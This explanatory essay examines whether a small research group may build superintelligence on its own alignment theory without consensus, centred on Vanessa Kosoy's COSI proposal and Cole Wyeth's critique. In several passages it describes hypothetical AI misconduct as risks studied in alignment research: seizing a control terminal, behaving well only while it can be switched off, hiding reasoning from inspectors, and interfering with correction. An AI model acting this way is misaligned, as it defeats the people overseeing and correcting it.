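# Should a research group build a powerful AI on its own alignment theory without scientific consensus?

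## What is the question, and who has raised it?

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. It matters most for artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but many researchers fear that an unaligned one would be fatal to humanity. *The Problem*, an essay that sets out this fear, cites two estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. He would tell governments that there is a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but in April 2024 he said his actual view was a risk of more than 50 percent.

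An alignment theory is an account, mathematical or empirical, of why a given design would be aligned. Suppose a small research group believes it has a sound one, but other researchers doubt the theory or cannot judge it. The group expects somebody else to build an unaligned superintelligence before those researchers reach agreement. Should the group build its own AI without the agreement of outside researchers or authorities? In 2026 two researchers argued briefly in public over a real case of this.

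### The exchange

On 15 May 2026 Cole Wyeth published *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, the training of a system by rewarding what it does.) Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, works on the mathematics of idealised intelligent agents. His work is therefore close to that of the people he was worried about, and he does not oppose theory as such.

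Wyeth's post is about why alignment is technically hard. A person's preferences are too complex for anyone to write down, so a machine has to learn them. There are too many possible situations for it to learn them well by watching, so it has to act and observe the results. But a machine competent enough to learn this way is also competent enough to interfere with its own training. Engineers normally deal with faulty learning by deploying a system, seeing what goes wrong and patching it. That works as long as humans can fix the damage afterwards. Wyeth argues that with a superintelligence they no longer can, and some mistakes become unrecoverable.

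One way around the difficulty would be to state the target mathematically before training begins. Wyeth doubts that anyone can do this reliably. Under the apparently harmless rule that the machine should serve whoever has access to a particular computer terminal, for example, a capable machine could seize the terminal and become its own master. He allows that a clean specification may exist, but thinks it would be very hard for researchers to be certain they had found it, since an unnoticed philosophical confusion could spoil their reasoning.

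Some readers of Wyeth's post rejected his starting point. One of the first commenters objected that language models already speak human languages, in which it is far easier to refer to a person than in a formula. The reply was that reinforcement learning tends to shift the model's language towards whatever earns reward.

In the passage on mathematical targets, Wyeth brought up computational superimitation (COSI), the approach of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). CORAL is the group of Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes online as "Diffractor". Wyeth said that COSI's assumptions are totally different from those of the better-known attempts, and that very few people understand them well enough to question them. He hoped that Kosoy and Appel would not "unilaterally decide that they have properly specified alignment" and try to build a superintelligence on that basis.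 He worried that two people might act on a theory that hardly anyone else can check, but he did not claim that the theory is wrong.

Kosoy replied in a comment that she did hope CORAL would build a superintelligence based on COSI or some later version of it, but only under four conditions.

The theory would first have to be "much, much more developed" than it is. Its assumptions would also need extensive validation in theory. She listed three kinds of work that could contribute to this: reducing the assumptions as far as possible to a simple, intuitive core, studying their implications in detail to see whether a coherent and convincing view emerges, and connecting them to what is known in physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. She also required extensive validation in practice, for which CORAL would build scaled-down models and study them with interpretability tools (methods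 for reading what goes on inside an AI system) derived from the theory. Finally, waiting for still stronger validation would have to be infeasible because unaligned superintelligence was about to emerge from other projects that refused to coordinate on a pause.

On the word "unilaterally", she said that CORAL is very interested in thoughtful critique from other researchers and will vocally support a global moratorium that would apply to CORAL too. If there is no moratorium, she said, CORAL does not commit to waiting for a global academic consensus "that will never come". She seems to have meant agreement on the theory, since that sentence refers back to her remark about stronger validation.

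How much weight can the comment bear? Kosoy said at the outset that she had not yet read the whole post and was responding to this one point. She spoke for herself and for CORAL, but added that Appel might have his own take, and in a group of two that is a large reservation. The comment is a considered statement of intent all the same, because its main lines go back several years. In *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, which she posted on the last day of 2023, Kosoy laid out what she called the conservative metastrategy:

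- stop all other work on AI capabilities, as far as possible;
- develop the mathematical theory of agents until it yields alignment proposals that deserve high confidence;
- test the theory in ways that carry little risk even if it is mistaken, and go back to the mathematics if the tests show problems;
- move on to more ambitious tests, until it is time to deploy an "AI defense system", which would protect the world from unaligned AI.

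She also said the main way this plan could fail was that research nobody had managed to stop might produce an unaligned system first. The 2023 procedure has no step for that case, but the 2026 comment adds one, which is to go ahead based on the validation available by then.

### What the conditions leave open

Taken literally, Kosoy's conditions are stricter than the scenario Wyeth feared, in which a group convinces itself that its theory is right and then builds. Kosoy also requires that a rival be about to finish, so even a thoroughly validated theory would not license CORAL to build if no rival were close. These requirements are hard to meet together, because maturing a theory and testing it on small models takes years, and the closer the rivals are, the fewer years remain. If a rival finishes before the theory is ready, the four conditions never hold at the same time, and on Kosoy's own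 terms CORAL does not build.

Kosoy also doesn't say who would judge whether her conditions are met, or set a threshold for "extensively" or "convincing." If most qualified researchers had to be convinced, the condition would amount to consensus on the theory, which she declines to commit to waiting for. So the judges must be a smaller group, in the extreme case only CORAL itself. Her interest in critique reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a group can welcome criticism, find it mistaken and proceed. In this respect, Wyeth's word "unilaterally" still applies after Kosoy's reply.

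Kosoy's position is more definite on a moratorium, meaning a binding halt to the development of superintelligence that applies to every builder. Some supporters of a moratorium would never allow superintelligence, while others would allow it once somebody can build it safely. Kosoy would accept a rule that stops CORAL along with everyone else, but she doesn't promise that CORAL will stop while others continue. These positions are consistent, because a halt by one small group would not affect its competitors. But they mean that the restraint on CORAL depends on what governments and rival companies do.

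### What CORAL is

CORAL is not currently building a superintelligence and is far from having the means to do so. Its undated funding appeal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists Kosoy and Appel as the team. In it, Kosoy says CORAL spent about 400,000 US dollars over the past year. The money came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (a British public funder), a donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and some of it went directly to Kosoy. She asked for about a year's salary and costs for a third researcher. Manifund, the website that hosts the appeal, lists it as not funded, with nothing raised.

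The work is mathematics, and the new researcher was to produce papers. Kosoy is CORAL's research lead, directs AI research at a sister organisation called ALTER, and is a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel. She says her research is the same in all three places, and calls it the learning-theoretic agenda. *Agent Foundations*, a page from MATS, a training programme where she has been a mentor, describes the agenda as an attempt at a foundational mathematical theory of approximately rational agents with limited computing power. In the funding appeal, Kosoy lists three current subjects: how learning algorithms exploit the fact that the world's regularities are built up from parts, how an agent can reason about its own thinking and avoid irreversible mistakes, and how agents can learn in a world that contains other agents.

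The ultimate aim is to prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions. One candidate method in the appeal is Physicalist Superimitation, which, judging by its name, is closely related to COSI. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy called Physicalist Superimitation a "hypothesized alignment protocol", designed to learn a user's values reliably and act on them. Later that year, in *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, she wrote that it was not yet detailed enough to implement and that the theory had a long way to go. Her first condition of 2026, that the theory must become much more developed, suggests that she still thinks so.

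The question is therefore about a possible future, but it is still worth settling early. A group that waits until it believes a rival is months from finishing will have to decide under pressure, with its own life's work at stake. The question also isn't specific to COSI, since any small group with its own theory could face the same choice.

### The argument, step by step

In a short comment, Kosoy gives conditions under which CORAL hopes to build a powerful AI. She does not argue that building it would then be right, which would be hard to do in so little space. That conclusion requires several more steps. In the list below, "stated" marks paraphrases of what she wrote, and "added" marks the further steps.

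1. The group's theory has matured, and its assumptions have held up in mathematical study and in scaled-down models. (Stated, as a condition.)
2. Validation of this kind gives good reason to expect that a superintelligence built on the theory would be aligned. (Added.)
3. The doubts of other researchers do not cancel that reason. (Added.)
4. Other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence, they refuse to coordinate on a pause, and no moratorium binds them. (Stated, as a condition.)
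5. Stronger validation, including a consensus among researchers on the theory, will not arrive before those projects finish. (Stated.)
6. The world's prospects are better if the group builds than if it stays out. (Added.)
7. The group may impose the remaining risk on people who have not agreed to it. (Added.)
8. No other course open to the group would do better. (Added.)

Conclusion: the group should go ahead alone.

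These premises need very different kinds of evidence. Whether the theory has held up is partly a matter of proof, since a competent mathematician can check that a guarantee follows from its assumptions without trusting the people who wrote it. Experiments have to help show whether those assumptions fit real humans and machines. The step from a validated theory to an aligned superintelligence is harder to support, because the tests cover small systems and the claim concerns a very large one. Wyeth's point about repair applies to this step: if the researchers drew the wrong conclusions from small models, they might get no second attempt.

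How much weight outsiders' doubts deserve depends partly on how many of them have worked through the mathematics and whether they found errors. If Wyeth is right that very few people understand COSI's assumptions, then rejection by everyone else is weak evidence against the theory, and the lack of a published refutation is weak evidence for it.

The claim about rival projects is the premise outsiders can check most easily, because they can assess the evidence without understanding any of CORAL's mathematics. That evidence includes measurements of what current systems can do, forecasts, companies' announced plans and the state of negotiations between governments. The claim also goes out of date fast. Kosoy's condition is that an unaligned superintelligence is "about to emerge", which requires more than a belief that somebody will build one someday. The record of earlier predictions that the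 moment had come is also relevant, because a group that always thinks its rivals are close will always conclude that the condition is met.

The useful evidence on consensus is how long researchers in other fields have taken to agree on comparable claims, and how many people can now examine this one. Kosoy's "never" could mean that researchers will not agree at all or only that they will not agree in time, and the second is enough for the argument.

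Even if the group's system has a good chance of being aligned, building it might not help. That also depends on how things would go without the system and whether a group of this size could finish first. The answers depend partly on budgets, computing power and the lead of the large companies.

Whether a few people may take such a risk on behalf of everyone else is a moral question that no experiment will settle. The evidence consists of arguments and the rules societies already apply when one party endangers another. The claim that no other course would do better can be false even if every other premise is true. For example, the group might do more good by giving its theory to someone better placed to use it. To find out, one would have to consider the options one by one and ask who would take up the theory, and on what terms.

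## What could show, short of consensus, that an alignment theory is right?

Kosoy's first three conditions require a mature theory, assumptions that hold up in theory, and assumptions that hold up in practice. Whether such evidence could be enough depends on what COSI would do and which of its assumptions matter most.

Kosoy herself described the approach in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), where she called it Physicalist Superimitation. She had earlier called it PreDCA, and she added in a later note that CORAL had renamed it computational superimitation (COSI). The 2023 account still appears to be the most detailed in public. The more recent posts on her author page cover regret bounds (limits on how much a learner loses compared with the best available behaviour), a new variant of online learning and recorded lectures, and none describes COSI more fully.

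The 2023 account informally specifies what the AI should aim for but contains no algorithm. Kosoy expected to start describing one only after substantial further work on the foundations.

### How COSI would work

A machine that imitates a person normally copies what the person does, mistakes included. A superimitator would work out what the person is trying to achieve and pursue it more competently. Kosoy wants the machine to find both the person and the person's goals through mathematical definitions. The AI starts with many hypotheses about the universe, each with a weight, and the simplest version of the procedure runs as follows:

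1. In each hypothesis, find all the agents.
2. Pick out the user among them.
3. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
4. Infer the user's utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes.
5. Choose the behaviour with the highest expected utility over all remaining hypotheses, counting in each one the utility of its own user.

Kosoy treats an agent as a kind of program, so finding the agents requires defining which programs the universe is running. The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, has no such definition. AIXI represents the world only as incoming observations and outgoing actions, which gives its own viewpoint a special status. For example, it might predict that the laws of physics will change when every pixel of its camera goes black, because that event is simple to describe in pixels. It might also conclude that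 it lives in a simulation, and the simulators it imagined could then influence its actions.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which CORAL now calls formal computational realism, describes the world through facts about computations. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if something in its physical history depends on the result. When somebody works out 7 × 9 on a calculator, the display depends on the answer, so the universe is running that computation. The same definition covers a brain making a decision. An AI that described the world this way could care about the person in front of it, not only about the camera images of that person.

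The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with ignorance by giving the agent a set of probability distributions over what might be true, instead of the single distribution a Bayesian agent holds. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst case across the set. Kosoy needs this because an AI that is part of the universe cannot contain a complete model of it, so none of the AI's detailed hypotheses will be exactly right.

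To decide which programs count as agents, Kosoy proposes a score. In simplified notation:

agency(π) = max over U, M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

Here π is the program's behaviour, U is a possible goal and M stands for possible beliefs. K is the length of the shortest description of something, and π′ ranges over every behaviour that serves the goal U at least as well as π does, given the beliefs M. A program scores highly if its behaviour serves some simple goal so well that only a long program could match it. The subtraction keeps a program from scoring highly just because someone can describe a goal that fits its behaviour. For example, the goal of doing exactly what a rock does takes as long to describe as the rock's behaviour, so the two lengths roughly cancel. The goal that gives the best score is the natural candidate for the program's actual goal.

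The AI still has to distinguish the user from every other agent in the universe. Kosoy imagines switching the AI on in a room with one person, who reads its output on a screen while it observes them through a camera. At first, this person has a shorter causal loop with the AI than any other agent does, which sets them apart. The AI would then imitate the user only as they were before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing their mind. Kosoy adds that the room must contain no other agents and that the threshold for agency must be right. Otherwise, the AI could mix another agent in with the user. She does not work out how to extend the method from one user to a group.

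Kosoy hopes to prove that such an AI would approximately maximise the user's utility, as judged from the user's own beliefs. The part about utility depends on the agency score and the research around it. The part about beliefs depends on her Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, under which two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar starting beliefs and mostly the same evidence, will reach similar conclusions. She has stated it only informally and has not proved it. Even a proof would help only if humans reason like physicalist agents, which she calls unclear.

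### The monotonicity problem

Until 2025 the framework could not represent ordinary human preferences. It allowed only preferences under which running more computations never makes things worse. Kosoy called this constraint, the monotonicity principle, "bizarre" in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Under it, destroying the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never be bad, however miserable its inhabitants. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, nothing can be worse than death. When a reader asked how such a framework could model people, who can easily imagine worse things than death, Kosoy said she didn't know and listed some possibilities, a few of which she considered weird.

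The constraint on preferences came from the framework's mathematics, which uses a "bridge transform" to turn beliefs about physics into beliefs about which computations are running. The original transform always allowed that the universe might run every computation, so an AI using it could never conclude that a given program was not running. A 2025 revision, with mathematics by Kosoy, drops possibilities that include more running computations than necessary. The AI can then conclude that some programs are not running, and the constraint disappears. Kosoy calls the solution "seemingly satisfactory" in a note added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

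The repair has a drawback. Ruling out some possibilities about the world can now create new possibilities about which programs are running, which should not happen and never did under the old transform. In one toy example, complete ignorance about how computations relate to physics turns into a confident belief that they are unrelated. This may prove harmless. The 2025 version also has a bigger gap, because it lacks a learning theory. Nobody had yet shown that a physicalist agent can learn about its world at a useful rate, and the safety proof Kosoy hoped for would need such a result.

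### Why start with theory?

With so much still missing, a group might prefer to build systems, watch them and correct what goes wrong. Kosoy argued against this approach, which she called "incrementalism", at the end of 2023 in the post that laid out her conservative metastrategy. She described it as roughly the plan that the more safety-conscious AI companies present: find an advance in capability by any means, look for a way to align the new system, check the result with experiments and interpretability tools, and repeat.

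One of her objections is that discoveries leak. Employees change jobs, companies publish, and less careful builders then add further advances before anyone has aligned the new system. She compares this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Theoretical results can leak too, but somebody usually has to do further work before they become dangerous.

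She also doubts that incrementalists can measure alignment. She says that, in practice, companies treat a system as aligned if it behaves well enough to sell. But an AI that wanted power might behave well as long as humans could switch it off. Its builders would need tools that reveal its motives, and without a theory they would struggle to know whether the tools worked.

AI progress may come in jumps. A new design could make existing alignment methods useless, and careful builders would fall behind while they looked for new ones.

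*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that experiments alone give little confidence about larger systems or new designs, whereas a theory can explain why a result should carry over. It also argues that every aspect of intelligent agency matters, because if researchers don't understand one, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity and an AI with it is probably unaligned.

A commenter on Kosoy's metastrategy post thought her classification was too simple. He listed about ten proposals that did not fit it well, including Yoshua Bengio's idea of an AI that acts purely as a scientist, and said it left out the political and organisational side of strategy. He also asked her to criticise the conservative strategy as thoroughly as its competitors. That request was fair, since Kosoy didn't discuss errors in the theory that her tests might miss. Other critics doubt that a mathematical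 theory of this kind is possible. Kosoy replied that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt before trying something else.

I find Kosoy's case against pure trial and error fairly strong, but it's a case for doing theory and gives little support to any particular theory. She herself considers the argument for a mathematical theory of agents much more robust than the argument for Physicalist Superimitation.

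### Is the theory developed enough?

Kosoy's first condition would presumably require at least a proof, or a strongly supported conjecture, that COSI is aligned. A proof would reduce the problem to becoming confident in its assumptions, though she does not claim it would bring certainty. Similarly, in computer security, a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a person who uses their birthday as a password.

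One of the most important assumptions is that there are no traps, which is what learning theorists call irreversible mistakes. The usual guarantees for a learning agent rely on this assumption, and without it, even coming close to the best behaviour can be computationally intractable. For COSI, the assumption also hides the problem that the AI's starting beliefs differ from the user's. If the AI can recover from its errors, this difference doesn't matter much, since evidence will correct its beliefs. Kosoy acknowledges that the real world contains traps and that the difference therefore matters, "but perhaps not critically". A proof that assumed there were no traps would be of little use here, because the fear about superintelligence is that some mistakes are permanent.

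The theory of how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour is also unfinished. Kosoy had conjectured that if an ideal agent's behaviour is optimal for two different utility functions, the two must be essentially equivalent. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked what happens in situations the agent never reaches. In Go, for example, a slightly different score for some strange position should not change the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was false, and a second counterexample disproved another variant. She thinks other versions might be true. The failure matters because an AI stronger than its user would take actions the user never takes, and in those cases the user's behaviour may be the weakest evidence of what the user wants.

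Real users are not ideal agents either. Kosoy points out that the AI could infer a goal perfectly only from a user who already pursued it perfectly, and such a user would need no help. With an ordinary user, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it better. She hopes to solve this by modelling the AI as having more computing power than the user. Another reader objected that some very capable agents might have low agency scores, because a powerful general optimisation method can have a short description. She agreed, and said a realistic score would have to account for computing time.

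CORAL should not build on the theory if somebody proves that, in a world with traps, the guarantee holds only if the AI's starting beliefs match the user's more closely than any designer could arrange. Research could continue after such a result, but the guarantee would no longer apply to the system CORAL wanted to build.

### Do the assumptions hold up in theory?

Kosoy's second condition relies on simplicity, coherence and connections with other sciences. She starts from plausible assumptions and sees what theory results. She counts the theory's richness, explanatory power and fit with other knowledge each as evidence that it is on the right track.

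A theory that solves problems it was not designed for deserves more confidence than one adjusted to fit each problem separately. Kosoy's physicalism has some evidence of this kind. She developed it mainly to remove the special status that agents like AIXI give to their own viewpoint, but it also gave her a way to describe preferences about things the agent never observes, and a way for an agent to reason about itself as part of the world. However, the same small group chose the problems and judged the solutions, and philosophy often has no independent answer to check against.

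Coherent theories can also be wrong. In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were vortices in the ether. His theory was wrong, even though it was simple, connected chemistry with fluid mechanics, and inspired good mathematics about knots.

The monotonicity problem is a closer example. When Filan (2022) interviewed Kosoy in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, her framework still had a consequence about human values that hardly anyone would accept. To her credit, Kosoy had pointed out the problem herself, but she kept the framework as her best guess and eventually found a repair. Keeping it was reasonable for a researcher, since many good theories have early difficulties. But this would be a poor rule for deciding whether to build a superintelligence, because a group that can always hope for a later repair will never have to give up its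 theory.

Links with cognitive science could provide a more independent check. COSI treats the user as an agent with a utility function, and many people object that humans don't have one. Kosoy replies that the word "aligned" makes sense only if people have more or less well-defined values. She adds that people often change their behaviour once they recognise it as irrational, which suggests to her that the irrationality is not part of what they want. If a person turns out to resemble several agents with different goals, she would consider extending the model. These replies are sensible, but they show only that the model might be useful, not that it would accurately recover a particular person's values.

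The same worry has a technical version, because the length of the shortest description depends on the programming language. Kosoy expects the inferred utility function to stay fairly stable across languages for a sufficiently agentic system, but not for a rock. Nobody knows whether humans are agentic enough. If researchers applied the method to realistic models of human decision-making and got substantially different values from equally reasonable languages, CORAL should not build the AI, because its estimate of what its user wants would depend partly on its designers' arbitrary choice of language.

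### Can small models show what a large one will do?

CORAL cannot start on the third condition yet, because until COSI has an algorithm there is nothing to scale down.

Kosoy complains that incrementalists have no reason to trust their instruments. Kosoy's plan to inspect the small models with tools derived from the theory answers that complaint. But if the theory is wrong about what a goal looks like inside a machine, the tools may be wrong in the same way and miss a dangerous goal. A better test would let outsiders train small models with secret goals, some of them deliberately bad, and ask CORAL to identify the goals.

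A harder problem is that results from small models may not hold for powerful ones. A small model that doesn't interfere with its overseers may share their goals, or it may be too weak to interfere. Wyeth's example in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* is a cat detector trained on indoor phone photographs, which probably won't work well on a drone. The change in circumstances is much larger for a superintelligence, which may also have an incentive to hide its reasoning from the people inspecting it.

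Paul Christiano, another alignment theorist, has argued that many of the relevant abilities can be tested before models become dangerous. For example, researchers can check whether they understand a model's internals, or whether the model can tell a test from real use. Kosoy would answer that theory and experiment together allow extrapolation that experiments alone do not. Both points have some merit. Engineers rely on small-scale models when they understand which quantities change with size. For COSI, the theory would have to predict in advance how behaviour changes as the AI becomes more capable, and those predictions would have to hold over a wide range of sizes.

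COSI would also have little to fall back on if the extrapolation failed. Kosoy is pessimistic about approaches based on corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction, because she finds the concept unnatural and hard to formalise. She thinks some weak forms may be feasible, but COSI does not depend on them. She also counts it as an advantage that the design does not constrain the AI's knowledge, methods or impact, because the AI then loses little capability. But if the AI identified the wrong user, the lack of these constraints would make the mistake much harder to contain.

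Researchers could study interference on a small scale by placing a model in a simulated world with a lever that blocks corrections or changes whom the model serves, then gradually making the model more capable. If a model passed every earlier test but then used the lever in a way the theory had ruled out, CORAL should stop. One clear case would be enough, because the theory would have failed where its builders most needed to rely on it.

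### Can anyone write the target in mathematics?

Wyeth's objection to mathematical targets applies even if all these tests go well. A target is misspecified if it differs from what its authors intended. His main examples are assistance games, in which a machine is uncertain about a person's goals and learns them from the person's behaviour. He thinks these work if the person is perfectly rational, or if somebody can precisely describe every departure from rationality. He also worries that a superintelligence would be dangerously unpredictable if the truth were something it could not learn.

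The best reply to him is that COSI includes a proposed answer to each of these difficulties. An AI that took over its user's terminal would not become its own user, because the user's identity depends on the causal loop at the beginning and the user's goals come from the past. The agency score allows for imperfect agents. Infra-Bayesianism was developed largely to handle worlds that don't match any of the agent's detailed hypotheses. The failures of assistance games therefore do not necessarily apply to COSI.

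His more general doubt about whether researchers could ever be certain of a specification still stands. The failed conjecture shows how easily an error can enter even a precisely stated part of the programme. But that precision also helped a reader find the error and Kosoy confirm it. In a vaguer theory, the error might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Other approaches may not avoid the problem either. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group that wants to explain the algorithms inside trained models, says it needs "something to align to", meaning a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, even if it is too slow to use in practice.

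Good evidence supports Wyeth's claim that few people understand COSI well enough to question it. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* calls her a deep fountain of knowledge but reports trouble understanding some aspects of her view. A reader of the original work on physicalism wrote that it might become much clearer after a year of learning the notation. Wyeth is better placed than most to understand COSI, since he read a draft of the 2025 revision and offered suggestions.

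Some of the people who understand the work are close to it. One of the more detailed favourable assessments in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* comes from Kosoy's husband, who discloses the relationship. His best guess is that, given enough time, some variant of the approach could become a provably aligned AI, subject to assumptions about human psychology and the like. There is some informed criticism, but not much. Another commenter there links to his own "mostly critical" review of infra-Bayesianism, which also covers physicalism.

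CORAL can improve this without waiting for consensus. A proof needs only a few competent, independent checkers, and Kosoy has already published lectures and exercises that could help train them. The assumptions about human values need a wider range of critics, including cognitive scientists who have no stake in the programme. What the group should conclude if those critics remain unconvinced, and whether the critics should have the power to stop a build, are separate questions.

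Specialists in learning theory can assess Kosoy and Appel's papers on regret bounds without any view about superintelligence. The rules for detecting agents, identifying the user and inferring the user's goals most need checking, because an error in any of them could give a superintelligence the wrong goal. They are also harder for outsiders to check, because they are still mostly informal.

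## What would a scientific consensus on alignment be, and is one likely in time?

Suppose CORAL publishes a finished version of COSI, with proofs and results from small models. Other researchers could then agree that the theory is true, that a particular system built on it is safe enough, or that building the system is acceptable, and they could agree on one of these without agreeing on the others.

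### Agreeing on a theory, a system or a decision

In April 2014 security researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypted much of the internet's traffic. Cryptographers did not dispute the mathematics of the encryption, but the software didn't check a message's actual length, so an attacker could read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. A mistake in the code that identifies the user could similarly make a COSI system fail, even if every theorem were correct.

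Agreement on safety can also come without a theory. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, though researchers still argue about how these drugs produce unconsciousness. Doctors consider them safe enough for routine use because they have watched a great many patients wake up. If Wyeth is right that a superintelligence's early mistakes might be unrecoverable, nobody could build such a record for COSI. Researchers would have to judge the system mostly by the theory behind it, plus whatever the small models showed.

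People who accept that a system is safe may still oppose building it. For example, COSI as Kosoy has described it serves a single user. A researcher could be convinced that it would serve that user faithfully and object to it for that reason.

Researchers can also disagree sharply about the theory but agree about whether to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one researcher gives COSI a 70 percent chance of working and another gives it 30 percent, but both give only 5 percent to a rival system that is about to be finished. Both could then prefer that CORAL build. Kosoy's fourth condition, the approaching rival, affects only agreement about building, because it makes the alternative to COSI worse but has no bearing on whether COSI is correct.

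Who is qualified to judge also depends on the question. Learning theorists can check the theory's proofs, but engineers and security testers would have to examine the AI itself. Researchers have no more authority to decide whether anyone should build it than the other people who would bear the risk.

### What "never" could mean

Kosoy wrote that the consensus "will never come" and immediately pointed readers back to her fourth condition. She therefore seems to mean that others will build a powerful AI before researchers agree, rather than the stronger claim that researchers could never agree on a theory like this, however long they had.

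If lack of time is the only obstacle to consensus, a moratorium removes it, and CORAL can wait for its critics to agree. But if researchers can never agree, a moratorium that ends only when they do is a permanent ban.

Mathematicians have agreed quickly on some major proofs and failed to agree on others. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, between November 2002 and July 2003. By 2006 several teams had worked through it, and mathematicians accepted it. Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory, in August 2012. It used a vocabulary he had developed over many years, which few people could follow. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him for a week and concluded that a central step had a gap. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him. A journal published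 the proof in 2021, but most number theorists outside his circle still do not accept it.

COSI looks more like the second case at present, since it has unfamiliar notation and very few independent readers. Computers can help with part of the problem. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres in 1998, referees spent years on the proof and could not fully certify it. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, in which software checked every logical step. CORAL could do the same with its theorems, so that outsiders would no longer have to trust its algebra. But software cannot check whether the mathematical definition of a user picks out the right person, or whether people have goals of the kind COSI tries to infer.

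Scientists tend to agree more slowly on assumptions like those. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, but most geologists didn't accept that continents move until the 1960s, after surveys of the sea floor. A reasonable guess is that agreement on COSI's proofs would take a few years if competent specialists decided to work on them. Agreement on its assumptions about human values could take decades. Neither period has begun, because the theory is unfinished. Kosoy's prediction is therefore plausible if rivals are even moderately close, but the evidence doesn't show that researchers could never agree.

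The prediction might also be self-fulfilling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes builders of superintelligence as stuck in a collective action problem, to the extent that they worry about catastrophe. It cites Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Every builder who reasons this way adds to the competition and shortens the time left to reach agreement. But according to *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, the researcher Geoffrey Irving said that companies present this as purely a coordination problem when they could stop unilaterally if they wanted to.

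This applies much less to CORAL than to Musk. No company will speed up because two mathematicians expect it to. Kosoy's prediction is more likely to affect her potential critics, who would need months to learn the notation and may not bother if they think CORAL will act before they finish. The prediction could also motivate critics, since anyone who fears that CORAL will act has a strong reason to look for errors. Her lectures and her invitation to critics should help, but CORAL could still use the prediction as an easy excuse if few people respond.

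### How far researchers agree now

The large recent surveys covered danger, timing and the pace of development, and they provide little evidence of how much support any particular alignment theory has.

AI Impacts, a research group, has polled machine-learning researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The organisers invited people who had published in six leading venues. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake.

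In one question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the same question to 241 language models, notes that researchers' answers had ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Because the answers varied so widely, the median does not show a consensus.

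Respondents were just as divided about the pace of AI development. When AI Impacts asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent the current speed and 34 percent slower. They came closest to agreeing on safety research, with 72 percent wanting more. As Portfolio notes, the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues. The answers were also nearly two years old when they were published.

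Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, covers a smaller, more recent poll of 103 researchers, which the publication Cybernews conducted from 1 to 9 October 2026. Nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Respondents disagreed about where the technology stood. While 22.3 percent thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches a well-trained person across many intellectual tasks, already existed, 52.4 percent thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8 percent found it not at all plausible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of surveyed researchers favoured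 slowing or stopping frontier development. That may well be the same poll with two answers added together, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Some of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought people generally overstate those risks. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

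Field suggests better communication as a remedy, and it would probably help. But familiarity and concern may go together partly because worried people choose to read about alignment. His sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship where he did the work. His finding that few machine-learning researchers know the basic vocabulary is more useful here, because a vote on COSI among them would mostly record opinions of a theory they had not studied.

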